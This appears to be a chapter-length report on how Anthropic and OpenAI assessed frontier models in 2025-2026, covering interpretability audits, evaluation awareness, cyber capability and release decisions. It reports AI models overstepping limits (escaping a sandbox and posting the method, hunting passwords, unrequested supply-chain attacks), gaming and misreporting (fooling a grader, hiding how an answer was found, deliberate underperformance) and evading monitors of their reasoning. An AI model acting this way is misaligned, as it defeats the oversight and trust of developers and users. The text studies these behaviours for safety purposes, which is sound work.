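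In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), Anthropic says its interpretability audit of the model was, as far as it knows, the first such audit of a frontier language model before release. By comparison, OpenAI published its study of CLIP's neurons two months after releasing the first CLIP weights.

### A model that noticed its tests

Anthropic tests much of Claude's behaviour with an automated auditor, another AI system that sets up a scenario, plays the other parts and looks for misconduct. Sonnet 4.5 called out the scenario or refused to go along with it in about 13% of these conversations. In one, the simulated user kept reversing its political opinions, and Sonnet 4.5 objected that people don't change their minds like that.

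Apollo tested an early version and found no strategic deception, compared with rates of up to 12% for other models. But it couldn't rule out that this was partly because the model recognized the tests, a caveat Fortune (2025) also reported.

If a developer discards every conversation in which the model mentions a test, the remaining conversations can still be misleading, because the model may sometimes recognise a test without saying so. The text may then contain no sign that it did.

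### What grew stronger during training

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of Sonnet 4.5 and compared an early version of the model with the final one. They averaged each feature's activation over all the tokens in a set of prompts and ranked the features by how much that average increased between the two versions.

One set consisted of 100 invented situations, which Anthropic calls honeypots. Each gives the model a motive and an opportunity for misconduct, such as a chance to delete incriminating files just before a compliance scan. The feature that grew most on these prompts was labeled "fake or suspicious content". In a set of blackmail scenarios, the two features that grew most were labeled "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". Hardly anything changed on ordinary documents.

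For the honeypots, the researchers measured the features only while the model was reading the prompt, so the growth couldn't have come from the model's remarks about being tested.

The feature labels may be inaccurate. On a set of financial-crime scenarios, the feature that grew most was labeled "Sexual/NSFW roleplay", which has no obvious connection with fraud. Perhaps the feature responds to role play in general and the label is too narrow, as labels for CLIP's neurons could be.

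The team also compared two models by exaggerating the difference between them. If *z* is a model's list of scores for the possible next tokens, they chose each token from

*z*(amplified) = *z*(new) + *α* · [*z*(new) − *z*(old)]

At *α* = 0 this is the new model, and at *α* = −1 it is the old one. At *α* = 1 it doubles the changes made by training, much as guidance in GLIDE exaggerates the effect of a caption. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the old model, amplification made Sonnet 4.5 mention that it was being tested more often and earlier, including in some cases where the ordinary Sonnet 4.5 had not mentioned it at all. This suggests that the ordinary model had recognized the test in those cases without saying so.

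### Suppressing the recognition of a test

None of this showed that recognising a test changed what the model did. To find out, the researchers suppressed 14 patterns of internal activity that they suspected of representing a test or a fiction. Ten were features from the autoencoder. They made the other four by subtracting the model's activations on one short text from its activations on another:

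*v* = *h*("The following is a fictional scenario.") − *h*("The following is a real scenario.")

While the model worked through a honeypot, the researchers subtracted *αv* from its activations at every token, which pushes the model towards treating the situation as real. They set the strength *α* by hand, because the change has no effect if *α* is too low and produces gibberish if it is too high.

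| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test | Misconduct, unaltered | Misconduct, one pattern suppressed | Misconduct, Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the pattern | About 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

As a control, the team steered ten randomly chosen features with equal strength. This caused no misconduct on the honeypots, so the increase didn't come simply from disturbing the network.

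Anthropic stresses that even the worst result did not exceed Sonnet 4's rate. This is weak reassurance on the honeypots, where the two rates, nine and eleven cases in 100, are too close to tell apart. Suppressing the most effective pattern could therefore have removed most of the new model's advantage on that test. The research-sabotage results are much more convincing, because a fall from over 40% to a few per cent is far too large for recognition of the test to explain, at least as far as these experiments could suppress that recognition.

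In one honeypot, the unaltered model refused to delete incriminating files and didn't mention a test. With a test-related pattern suppressed, it did its routine work and then deleted them. This is consistent with the unaltered model having silently recognised the test. But the altered model also skipped its usual reasoning about whether to delete the files, and Anthropic acknowledges that the change may simply have damaged its reasoning.

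Longer conversations with the automated auditor gave a similar result. In one, Sonnet 4.5 managed a mine whose waste was poisoning villages downstream. The unaltered model identified the scenario as a test and stopped. With "fake or suspicious content" suppressed, it continued production after a clinic reported 47 patients with acute poisoning. In general, the altered model went along with harmful instructions more often but did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own.

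The researchers then checked whether the features predicted the model's behaviour when nobody interfered with them. They took ten responses to each honeypot from an earlier version of the model, because the final version gave too few responses that didn't mention a test. Among such responses from the earlier version, four of the features predicted misconduct only slightly better than chance. Recognising a test therefore seems to explain a small part of the ordinary variation in the model's behaviour, although suppressing that recognition can have a larger effect.

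The honeypots also closely resembled situations Anthropic had used in training. Good behaviour on them may partly result from that training, which is another reason to give more weight to the other tests.

### What the audit meant for Sonnet 4.5's release

Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections for models that might help people with basic technical training make weapons. Anthropic chose this level because the model did better than Claude Opus 4.1 on many capability tests and because the company couldn't clearly rule out the risk. It didn't mention the interpretability findings when it explained the choice.

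The audit instead supported the broader judgment that Sonnet 4.5 was probably among the most trustworthy models released so far. Zvi Mowshowitz, as an outside observer, reached a similar view in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*. He thought awareness of the tests could explain much of the improvement in safety, but pointed out that the model had also improved on tests that looked just like ordinary use.

The findings had a clearer effect on the tests. Anthropic called them an urgent sign that its scenarios needed to be more realistic. When it released a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, it declined to publish full results for its scenarios about blackmail, murder and financial crime, according to a passage from that model's card quoted by Willison. Haiku 4.5 had often said it was in a test, and Anthropic expected that it had recognised the other tests without saying so. The company no longer trusted these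 scenarios to predict real behaviour.

### Inside Claude Mythos Preview

By April 2026 Anthropic was using interpretability much more widely. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) has about thirty pages on the model's internal activity. However, many of the experiments used early versions that may behave differently from the final one.

One newer tool, the activation verbalizer, was a version of the model that Anthropic trained to describe the activations at a single token in ordinary language. This avoids having to name thousands of features, but the descriptions can include invented details. Anthropic therefore trusts a description more when the same idea appears at several tokens.

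The company also monitored features during training. It chose features for subjects such as deception and unsafe behaviour, and flagged any conversation in which one of these features was more active than in 99% of a reference set. Claude helped sort the flagged conversations and remove harmless ones, such as fiction about a deceiver, and people read the most worrying ones. In one, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched a computer for files about how its task would be graded.

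Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that it found this way, but it never used the features' activity directly to train the model. Doing so might have taught the model to suppress the features without changing its behaviour, which would have made the monitor useless.

Anthropic had told one early version not to read certain database records that contained the answer to its task. The model ran a careless search that returned the answer anyway. No worrying feature was active when it wrote the search, which suggests that it found the answer by accident. Features related to cheating then became active, and the model submitted the answer without saying how it had found it. It also widened its stated margin of error to make the result look less suspicious. The model mentioned this last step in its written reasoning, so someone reading that could have caught it.

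In another case, Anthropic told the model to complete a task without macros. The model used them anyway and added an otherwise useless line to its program declaring that it had not. Its written reasoning never mentioned grading, but the verbalizer described the line as a trick to fool an automated checker.

The tools sometimes gave different results. When the model deleted a test file after Anthropic had told it not to modify such files, the verbalizer's output described concern about a grader at about 10% of the tokens. The sparse autoencoder showed features for rule-breaking but none for graders. Anthropic favored the verbalizer's result and suspected that the autoencoder was too small to have learned the right feature. That may be correct, but the researchers did not test whether the apparent concern about grading affected what the model did.

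They did run such tests on other misconduct. An early version had searched a computer's memory for passwords it wasn't supposed to have, and a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search. Suppressing the feature made the model stick to ordinary methods. Strengthening it also stopped the search, because the model refused to continue. In a different experiment, strengthening patterns for calm emotions made the model more likely to take destructive actions, and strengthening those for frustration made it less likely, apparently because it reasoned before acting. A developer can't assume that a feature active during misconduct causes it.

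### How often Mythos Preview recognised a test

Anthropic reported that in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, the model privately considered whether it was being tested. The figure depends heavily on what counts as a transcript.

| Unit of counting | Signs that the model recognised a test |
|---|---|
| Single turns by the model | 7.6%, with another 9.4% unclear |
| Conversations, as the model sees them | About 29% |
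| Full investigations, which may contain several conversations | More than half |

The count for conversations includes only silent recognition. Some investigations ended with more open discussion of the test, so the last row may exaggerate the problem. In real coding sessions by Anthropic's staff, only seven of about 2,700 turns showed such signs. The contrast is encouraging, but ordinary coding rarely involves the high stakes of these tests, and the tool might give more false alarms in dramatic situations.

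The researchers again suppressed patterns related to testing. Misconduct rose moderately, mostly because the model cooperated more with people trying to misuse it, but remained below the normal rate for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. This result is stronger than the one from the honeypots for Sonnet 4.5, although it also comes from an early version of the model.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that the problem persisted in another new model, Claude Sonnet 5. The model's internal activity suggested that it could largely distinguish tests from real use, though Anthropic had so far seen only modest effects on its behaviour.

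### Who could use Mythos Preview, and why

The first decision about access to Mythos Preview concerned Anthropic's own staff. The company had normally let staff use a new model as soon as the model passed the tests run during training. This time it added a 24-hour review before allowing widespread internal use, because it feared the model might damage internal systems. Interpretability researchers took part, and one check repeated the automated audit while suppressing the model's recognition that it was being tested. The reviewers found no sign of a consistent harmful goal, and staff began using the model on 24 February.

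The review missed the worst behaviour. In a later test, a simulated user asked an early version to break out of a restricted computer and contact the researcher. The model succeeded, then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. Other early versions hunted for passwords or hid changes they had made. Anthropic learned of the most serious problems through monitored use, and acknowledged that the review had not tested enough of the long tasks in which they occurred. Anthropic adjusted training several times in response and saw no comparably severe cases in the final version.

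The second decision, which Anthropic announced in April, was not to make the model generally available. Anthropic instead gave access to organisations that maintain important software, under terms that limited its use to cybersecurity. The programme, called Project Glasswing, was meant to help them find and fix weaknesses in their systems.

Anthropic said it had withheld the model "largely" because of its hacking ability. The evidence for that ability was entirely behavioural:

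- The model found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and wrote programs to exploit them.
- It solved all 35 puzzles that Anthropic used from a public hacking benchmark, in every one of ten attempts.
- On a set of 1,507 known flaws in real software, it reproduced 83%, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6.
- An outside tester found that it could complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours. No other frontier model had done so.

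It still failed a simulated attack on industrial equipment. The company network had no active defenders, so the outside results show that it could attack small, poorly protected networks, but not how it would fare against a well-defended one.

The evidence suggests that interpretability findings did not drive the decision. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-behaved model but also thought it posed the greatest risk from misbehaviour, because people would trust it with harder and longer tasks. It judged this risk manageable and gave partners the model with a warning not to use it where a reckless action could cause lasting harm. The model's cyber capability explains why Anthropic chose partners that run critical software and limited what they could do with the model, whereas worry about its motives would not explain that choice of partners.

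Anthropic also stated that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for catastrophic risks, had not required it to withhold the model. The decision to withhold it was therefore voluntary.

In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz calls the model the first since GPT-2 that its developer initially withheld entirely from the public. That overlooks Google's Imagen, and OpenAI released a small version of GPT-2 immediately. His comparison of the developers' reasons for withholding their models is better. In 2019 OpenAI was worried about hypothetical harms, whereas Anthropic had working attacks on real software.

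Anthropic also used interpretability in its safeguards, running probes on the model's internal activity to detect misuse by its partners. The probes covered clearly forbidden work, such as writing computer worms, and ambiguous work that both defenders and attackers do. For these partners, the probes only raised an alert. Anthropic planned to block the forbidden uses, and many of the riskier ambiguous ones, in models it released more widely.

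### One model with two levels of safeguards

Two months later, Anthropic offered a more powerful model to the public and to selected partners at the same time. The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) describes them as two configurations of one model. Mythos 5 went first to partners in Project Glasswing, according to *Behold Mythos!* from DeepLearning.AI, while paying customers could use Fable 5.

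The difference is in the system around the weights. Fable 5's system can pass requests about restricted subjects to a weaker model. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, found that it sent a very broad, sometimes comically broad, range of biology questions to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 also restricted work that could help someone train a frontier model, which he thought was aimed at Anthropic's rivals. Anthropic later changed this restriction to pass those requests to an Opus model too. Customers had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days.

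This arrangement lets a developer give most people most of a model's abilities without training a second one. One drawback is that biologists and others with legitimate questions get answers from a weaker model. The arrangement also works only if the model is hosted, because anyone with Fable 5's weights would have something close to Mythos 5.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same network, so interpretability findings can't explain the difference in access. Anthropic's stated reason for offering two forms was again the model's capabilities. Because the network is shared, Anthropic said Fable 5's alignment would be similar to Mythos 5's, which it had rated about as good as Opus 4.8's. This at least avoids the guesswork that OpenAI faced with its larger CLIP models.

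Access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 ended abruptly on 12 June, three days after the date of their system card. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, which keeps an archived copy of the card, attributes the suspension to a US government export-control directive and says Anthropic was working to restore access. The stated reason was a legal order, not a new finding about the models. The government could cut off use this quickly because the weights were on Anthropic's servers.

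Anthropic kept the two-part arrangement for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are again the same model with different safeguards, and published their system card on 1 September. Fable 5.1 was available for general use, with restrictions in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Opus 5.5 followed later that month.

### Reading what a model is ready to say

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic proposed the Jacobian lens, a way to find the ideas a model could put into words at a given moment, whether or not it does (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues, 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). A Jacobian is a table of slopes showing how much each output of a system changes when each input changes slightly. The lens measures how an internal activation affects the model's eventual outputs, averaged over many contexts (Bownds,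 2026, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*). Averaging separates what the activation generally leads the model to say from effects specific to one sentence.

If a model writes nothing about being tested, the lens could still reveal activations that would generally lead it towards words such as "evaluation". Sparse autoencoders need someone to name each feature, and activation verbalizers may invent details, but the lens's readings come from measured effects on the model's own words. The lens would therefore be a useful third check when the other two methods disagree, as they did over the deleted test file. It would miss any processing that affects behaviour but that the model cannot report, and the paper argues that much of a model's processing is of this kind.

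### Pictures left out

Claude models accept images, and Sonnet 4.5 can use screenshots to operate a computer. However, Anthropic states that its alignment evaluations of Sonnet 4.5 did not include image inputs and that it hoped to add them later. The internal audit also used text prompts.

The section on Mythos Preview's internal activity also doesn't describe any study of how the model represents pictures. One flagged conversation involved operating a web browser, but the analysis covered how the model got around a restriction, not what it saw.

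This is a serious gap in the evidence for a multimodal model. CLIP's neurons often responded to both pictures and words. A feature such as "fake or suspicious content" might also respond to an artificial-looking screenshot, or it might respond only to text. If the model recognizes tests differently in pictures than in text, a text-based audit could misjudge how it will behave when it uses a computer.

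### What outside testers could check

Anthropic examined its own product with tools that outsiders couldn't apply to it, which is an obvious objection to these assessments. It chose which features to study, named many of them, and decided which experiments to publish.

Outside testing addresses part of the objection. Before releasing Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic gave late versions to Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute got access on 22 September and the card was published that month, so it had at most a little over a week. Its results, printed in the card, support one of the main interpretability findings. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested without prompting in 16.6% of the institute's scenarios, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4. But when asked directly whether a situation was a test, Sonnet 4.5 did no better than earlier models. This fits Anthropic's interpretation that training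 made the model's recognition of tests more prominent without giving it a new ability.

External evaluators gave Mythos Preview conversations in which it already appeared to have sabotaged its safeguards, and it was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue the sabotage. Government organisations also tested the model, as did METR and Epoch AI, two research organisations that measure AI capabilities.

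The results Anthropic quotes from these groups concern what the models did or wrote, including Apollo's reading of Sonnet 4.5's written reasoning. They can confirm that a model behaves as Anthropic says, but not that a feature means what its label suggests or that Mythos Preview silently considered that it might be in a test in 29% of conversations.

The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache discussed the work on the Jacobian lens with Jack Lindsey, one of the researchers, over several rounds before publication, and their questions led to changes in the paper (*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, 2026). Anthropic published their comments with those of other invited experts in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. *J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face, reproduced a small example of the method on an open model.

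Open weights let outsiders test whether Anthropic's interpretability tools work at all, and a method that fails on open models would deserve little trust on Claude. But a method that works well in general can still give misleading results in a particular case, and only Anthropic's own researchers were in a position to notice if that happened with Claude.

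## GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra: limited access and a shelved release

Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, largely because of its hacking ability. OpenAI faced a similar choice with GPT-6 Astra that August. It began releasing the model within a month, but required separate access for the strongest cyber abilities. A few weeks later, it shelved the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its behavior in tests.

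### From a warning to a release in four weeks

In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the level above High in its framework for severe risks. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of these things:

- find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help
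- devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a broad goal.

Earlier that summer, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a hacking test. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra because of the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Warned that Astra might be Critical and paused internal work on it that did not meet new security rules |
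| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training of its latest models, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical, its first model at that level |
| 3 September | Began the release and published the system card |

The pauses affected OpenAI's own research, because a model that can attack computer systems is a risk even before customers have it. OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its expanded monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

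### The evidence for the Critical level

Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, a public test built from 41 known flaws in a browser component. OpenAI was wary of this result because Astra may have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, so it recalled a different published one and used that. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI then built a similar test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and also found two flaws that the software's maintainers didn't know about.

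OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the most direct evidence, which came from attempts to attack real software in a laboratory. Experts supervised Astra but could not give it ideas. It built a working attack on a browser in 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the official version's protections, and Astra adapted its attack to the official version in another 12 hours. It also took control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

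Irregular, an outside security company, found a large improvement but did not fully confirm this account. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The first definition of Critical also requires success against "many" such systems, but OpenAI's laboratory examples cover one browser and one operating system. The designation therefore looks like a cautious reading of the evidence. OpenAI withheld the products' names to protect systems that might still have the flaws, so outsiders can't judge how hard the targets were.

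### One model with different limits

The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reported that OpenAI first gave access to selected customers. The standard version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI planned to allow these requests first for a small group of testers, then for approved defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

When OpenAI asked the standard version to build working demonstrations of security flaws, it completed 2.4% of the tasks, compared with 92% with Daybreak Blue. Even with Daybreak Blue, the model fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of cyber requests, many of them outside the programme's purpose. OpenAI had mainly widened the group of users with DALL·E 2, but with Astra it also varied what each group could do, much as Anthropic had with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

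OpenAI also tested Astra's refusals against jailbreaks. Without the additional filters, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warned that the filters might interrupt harmless work, including work unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026) reports that Google also restricted early access to its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, announced on 30 September. A company may limit early use because it lacks computing capacity, so a restricted launch isn't by itself evidence of danger.

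### Two views of Astra's conduct

Limiting who can use Astra does little to reduce the second risk OpenAI identified, that the model might attack something nobody had asked it to attack. Tests by OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave very different impressions of this risk.

AISI tested whether Astra, when given a simulated hacking challenge, would leave its assigned target and tamper with outside software that other programs depend on, which is known as a supply-chain attack. In each challenge, earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. Other AI models simulated every response, so no real system was at risk. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reported AISI's comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI ran a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off,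 so the results are for the model without some of its usual protections.

| Test | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked a planted target instead of doing its task | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Looked for a way around a warning | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Falsified data in simulated research | Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |
| Completed an unrequested supply-chain attack | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

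The first three rows support OpenAI's description of Astra as its most aligned model to date, but the fourth shows that the improvement did not extend to every situation. OpenAI's planted-target test used only two kinds of target, and Astra's training had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. AISI's figure may also partly reflect ability, because a model needs skill to complete such an attack.

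Clearer instructions greatly reduced Astra's misbehavior. In the AISI results that OpenAI printed in the system card, Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. The 12% rate is well below 29.2%, so the runs behind those two figures probably differed in some way.

In a subset of runs likely to produce the behaviour, Astra always considered the limits of the task in its written reasoning, so it had not simply overlooked them. It often asked the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. It also often considered that the environment might be fake. If Astra attacked only when it had correctly recognised a simulation, the test would be much weaker evidence of how it behaves in real use. AISI was still investigating this, and pointed out that other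 companies' models had wrongly described real environments as simulated before exceeding their limits.

The same doubt applies to Astra's good results. In Apollo's tests, Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo had three days for testing and concluded that the low rates of misconduct were not substantial evidence either way.

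### When written reasoning becomes less useful

Much of this evidence relies on a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. OpenAI has a second model check this text for signs of misconduct. On the day of the release, OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that this monitoring worked less well on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol.

To measure this, OpenAI gave the monitoring model Astra's reasoning, its actions, or both, and asked whether Astra had done a particular thing, such as cheating on a coding task. The score combines two rates:

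*g*² = (share of real cases the monitor catches) × (share of innocent cases it clears)

A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero because it clears no honest work. The monitor generally scored lower on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol when it was given only the reasoning. It scored higher on Astra when it was given only the actions, and lower when it was given everything.

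The main cause was that Astra wrote less, and sometimes nothing. It also has less need to write out its reasoning. AISI estimated that, without any written reasoning, Astra could solve half of the competition maths problems that would take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have seen some of the problems before.

Astra is also better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI gave the models instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly.

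OpenAI told Astra to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading Astra's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Undetected underperformance could undermine the capability tests that determine a model's risk level. This matters little for cybersecurity, where Astra scored high enough to be rated Critical anyway. It matters more for biology, where OpenAI rated Astra below Critical partly because of low scores. OpenAI reported no sign that Astra had deliberately underperformed without being told to.

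Other results were more reassuring. When Astra had to solve a hard maths problem secretly while writing software, a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions detected this every time. OpenAI concluded that Astra can't yet hide complicated reasoning inside innocent-looking text.

OpenAI released Astra despite the weaker monitoring because its alignment tests suggested that the model was more likely to respect restrictions. This argument is partly circular because one of those tests used a monitor that judged misconduct partly from the model's written reasoning. In that test, which replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misconduct and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. A model whose reasoning reveals less could get fewer flags without behaving better. The planted-target test avoids this problem because an attack on the target is visible in the model's actions.

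Some researchers worried about Astra's design. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had used looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more computation before it writes anything. The experts it quoted mainly feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further. OpenAI was "quite confident" that design changes did not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. Gizmodo noted that OpenAI researchers had co-written a paper the previous year calling the monitoring of a model's reasoning valuable but "fragile".

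### What OpenAI measured inside Astra

Reading a model's reasoning is a behavioural test, because the reasoning is text the model produces and can leave out what determined the answer. Interpretability could find a relevant pattern even when the model has written nothing.

OpenAI uses Astra's internal activity mainly to catch problems as they happen. It trains activation classifiers, which work much like the linear probes described earlier, to recognise patterns that precede harmful output. In some higher-risk uses, a detection pauses the answer while another system checks whether the content is harmful. OpenAI's internal monitoring also starts with such classifiers, which run at every token and pass suspicious cases to systems that read the model's reasoning and actions.

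These detectors are useful as alarms, but they don't explain why Astra behaves as it does. The alignment results in the system card come from actions and written text, and OpenAI says it is investigating alternatives to reading the chain of thought, including activation-based monitoring. It reports no experiment like Anthropic's, in which researchers suppressed a model's recognition that it was being tested to see whether its behaviour got worse. OpenAI instead had another model read Astra's reasoning and judge whether awareness of oversight had influenced its actions, a judgement OpenAI acknowledged was "necessarily not causal".

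Astra accepts images, and OpenAI tested how it responds to forbidden requests that combine pictures with text. OpenAI found that it generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests were behavioural, and OpenAI reported no study of how Astra represents pictures internally.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September that the company had dropped the plan. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

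In internal tests, the model sometimes continued a project without asking the user's permission, or tried to use outside tools when that was unsafe. It also deceived users more often than its predecessor, for example by misreporting what it had done. Jain gave no failure rates in her quoted remarks, so it is hard to tell how far the model fell short.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports one improvement, that the model was less likely to give up when a task became hard. Jain described a trade-off, which could arise if a model trained to keep trying treats a missing permission as one more obstacle to get around. AISI's simulations had put GPT-6 Astra under similar pressure by telling it that earlier attempts had failed.

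OpenAI said it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of what the model tended to do, which differs from Anthropic's reason for restricting Claude Mythos Preview. Separate access for trusted users would not fix the problem, because a model that misreports its work is a problem for honest customers too. OpenAI was also under outside pressure. For example, Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop it from deploying new models without external safety checks. That pressure may have made the company more cautious, but Jain's explanation was specific to the model.

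The decision came days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent in training had got around its internet restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* makes clear that the agent was a different model. GPT-6 Astra stayed in use, and on 29 September OpenAI added a section to its system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on it.

OpenAI planned to keep GPT-6.1 Astra's base model for use in later GPT-6 models, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. It would first train the base model further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. This suggests that OpenAI thought it could correct the behaviour without starting again. When it announced the plan, training of its most advanced models was still on hold after the chatbot incident.

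## Estimating the added risk of published weights, and opening models to outside review

When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it could still plan to correct the model because nobody else had the weights. A developer that publishes weights loses that option, so it has to estimate the risk beforehand. Most developers now frame this as marginal risk, meaning what people could do with the model that they can't already do. The estimate depends heavily on which people and which existing tools the developer considers.

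### Six steps for judging marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues turned the idea into a method, borrowing from the way computer-security specialists plan for attacks.

1. **Identify the threat.** Name the misuse, how someone would carry it out, who that person is and what resources they have.
2. **Describe the existing risk.** Establish how much of this harm people can already do without open models.
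3. **Describe the existing defences.** These may be technical, such as spam filters, or legal.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** Work out what the open model lets an attacker do that is new, and whether the existing defences would stop it.
5. **Judge how easily society could adapt.** People may strengthen old defences or build new ones, sometimes with the same models.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** An estimate may depend, for example, on how fast models improve.

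They applied these steps to seven published studies of misuse and found six of the studies incomplete. On their own, those six couldn't show that open models had made misuse worse, though they weren't necessarily wrong.

Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two examples. They judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, since attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the new ones too. But they judged the added risk considerable for sexual images made without consent, because open image generators let people with little skill target a specific person, and many run on a phone or laptop.

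The first of those judgements dates from February 2024. Claude Mythos Preview has since found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and written programs to exploit them, so anyone assessing an open model of similar ability today would have to repeat the assessment from step 4.

### Recognising people with CLIP

CLIP makes a useful test of the method, because OpenAI worried about surveillance but released the weights anyway.

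Suppose a man with an ordinary computer and no special training photographs a stranger in the street and wants to learn her name. He can already use purpose-built face recognition software. It converts a face into a list of numbers, so that two photographs of the same person give similar lists, and compares that list with those of labelled faces. One labelled photograph of the woman may be enough. Free software for this existed for years before CLIP, and some websites offer face searches as a service.

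Existing defences include privacy laws that restrict the collection of face data and social networks' bans on mass copying of photographs. They work better against companies than against an individual at home, but that was already true before CLIP.

CLIP adds very little to this threat. It chooses from names the user types, so he would need a list that already included hers. Its training data must also have included enough captioned pictures of her. Even with celebrities, it made more mistakes as the list grew longer. He could instead use CLIP's image encoder to compare her photograph with labelled ones, but he would then be building a face-recognition system from a less suitable component.

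The answer changes if a security agency wants to find everyone in its footage who carried a particular banner. Face recognition can't search for a banner, but CLIP accepts any typed description. CLIP was poor at small details in OpenAI's tests, so the added risk may have been modest, but it wasn't zero. Laws about face data may not cover this kind of search, which makes step 5 harder. An assessment of "surveillance" in general would have mixed the two threats.

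The main uncertainty is that OpenAI tested face recognition only on famous people. The estimate also depends on what the released model is compared with. Kapoor and colleagues allow a comparison with a hosted version of the same model, and OpenAI could have programmed a hosted CLIP to reject lists of names. But they require the assessor to check how well such safeguards work instead of assuming that hosting makes a model safe.

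The method isn't enough to decide whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues point out that it offers no way to weigh the benefits of release against the added risk, or to account for what people lose if a developer withholds a model. It also covers only the dangers someone has thought of.

### Training a model to be as dangerous as possible

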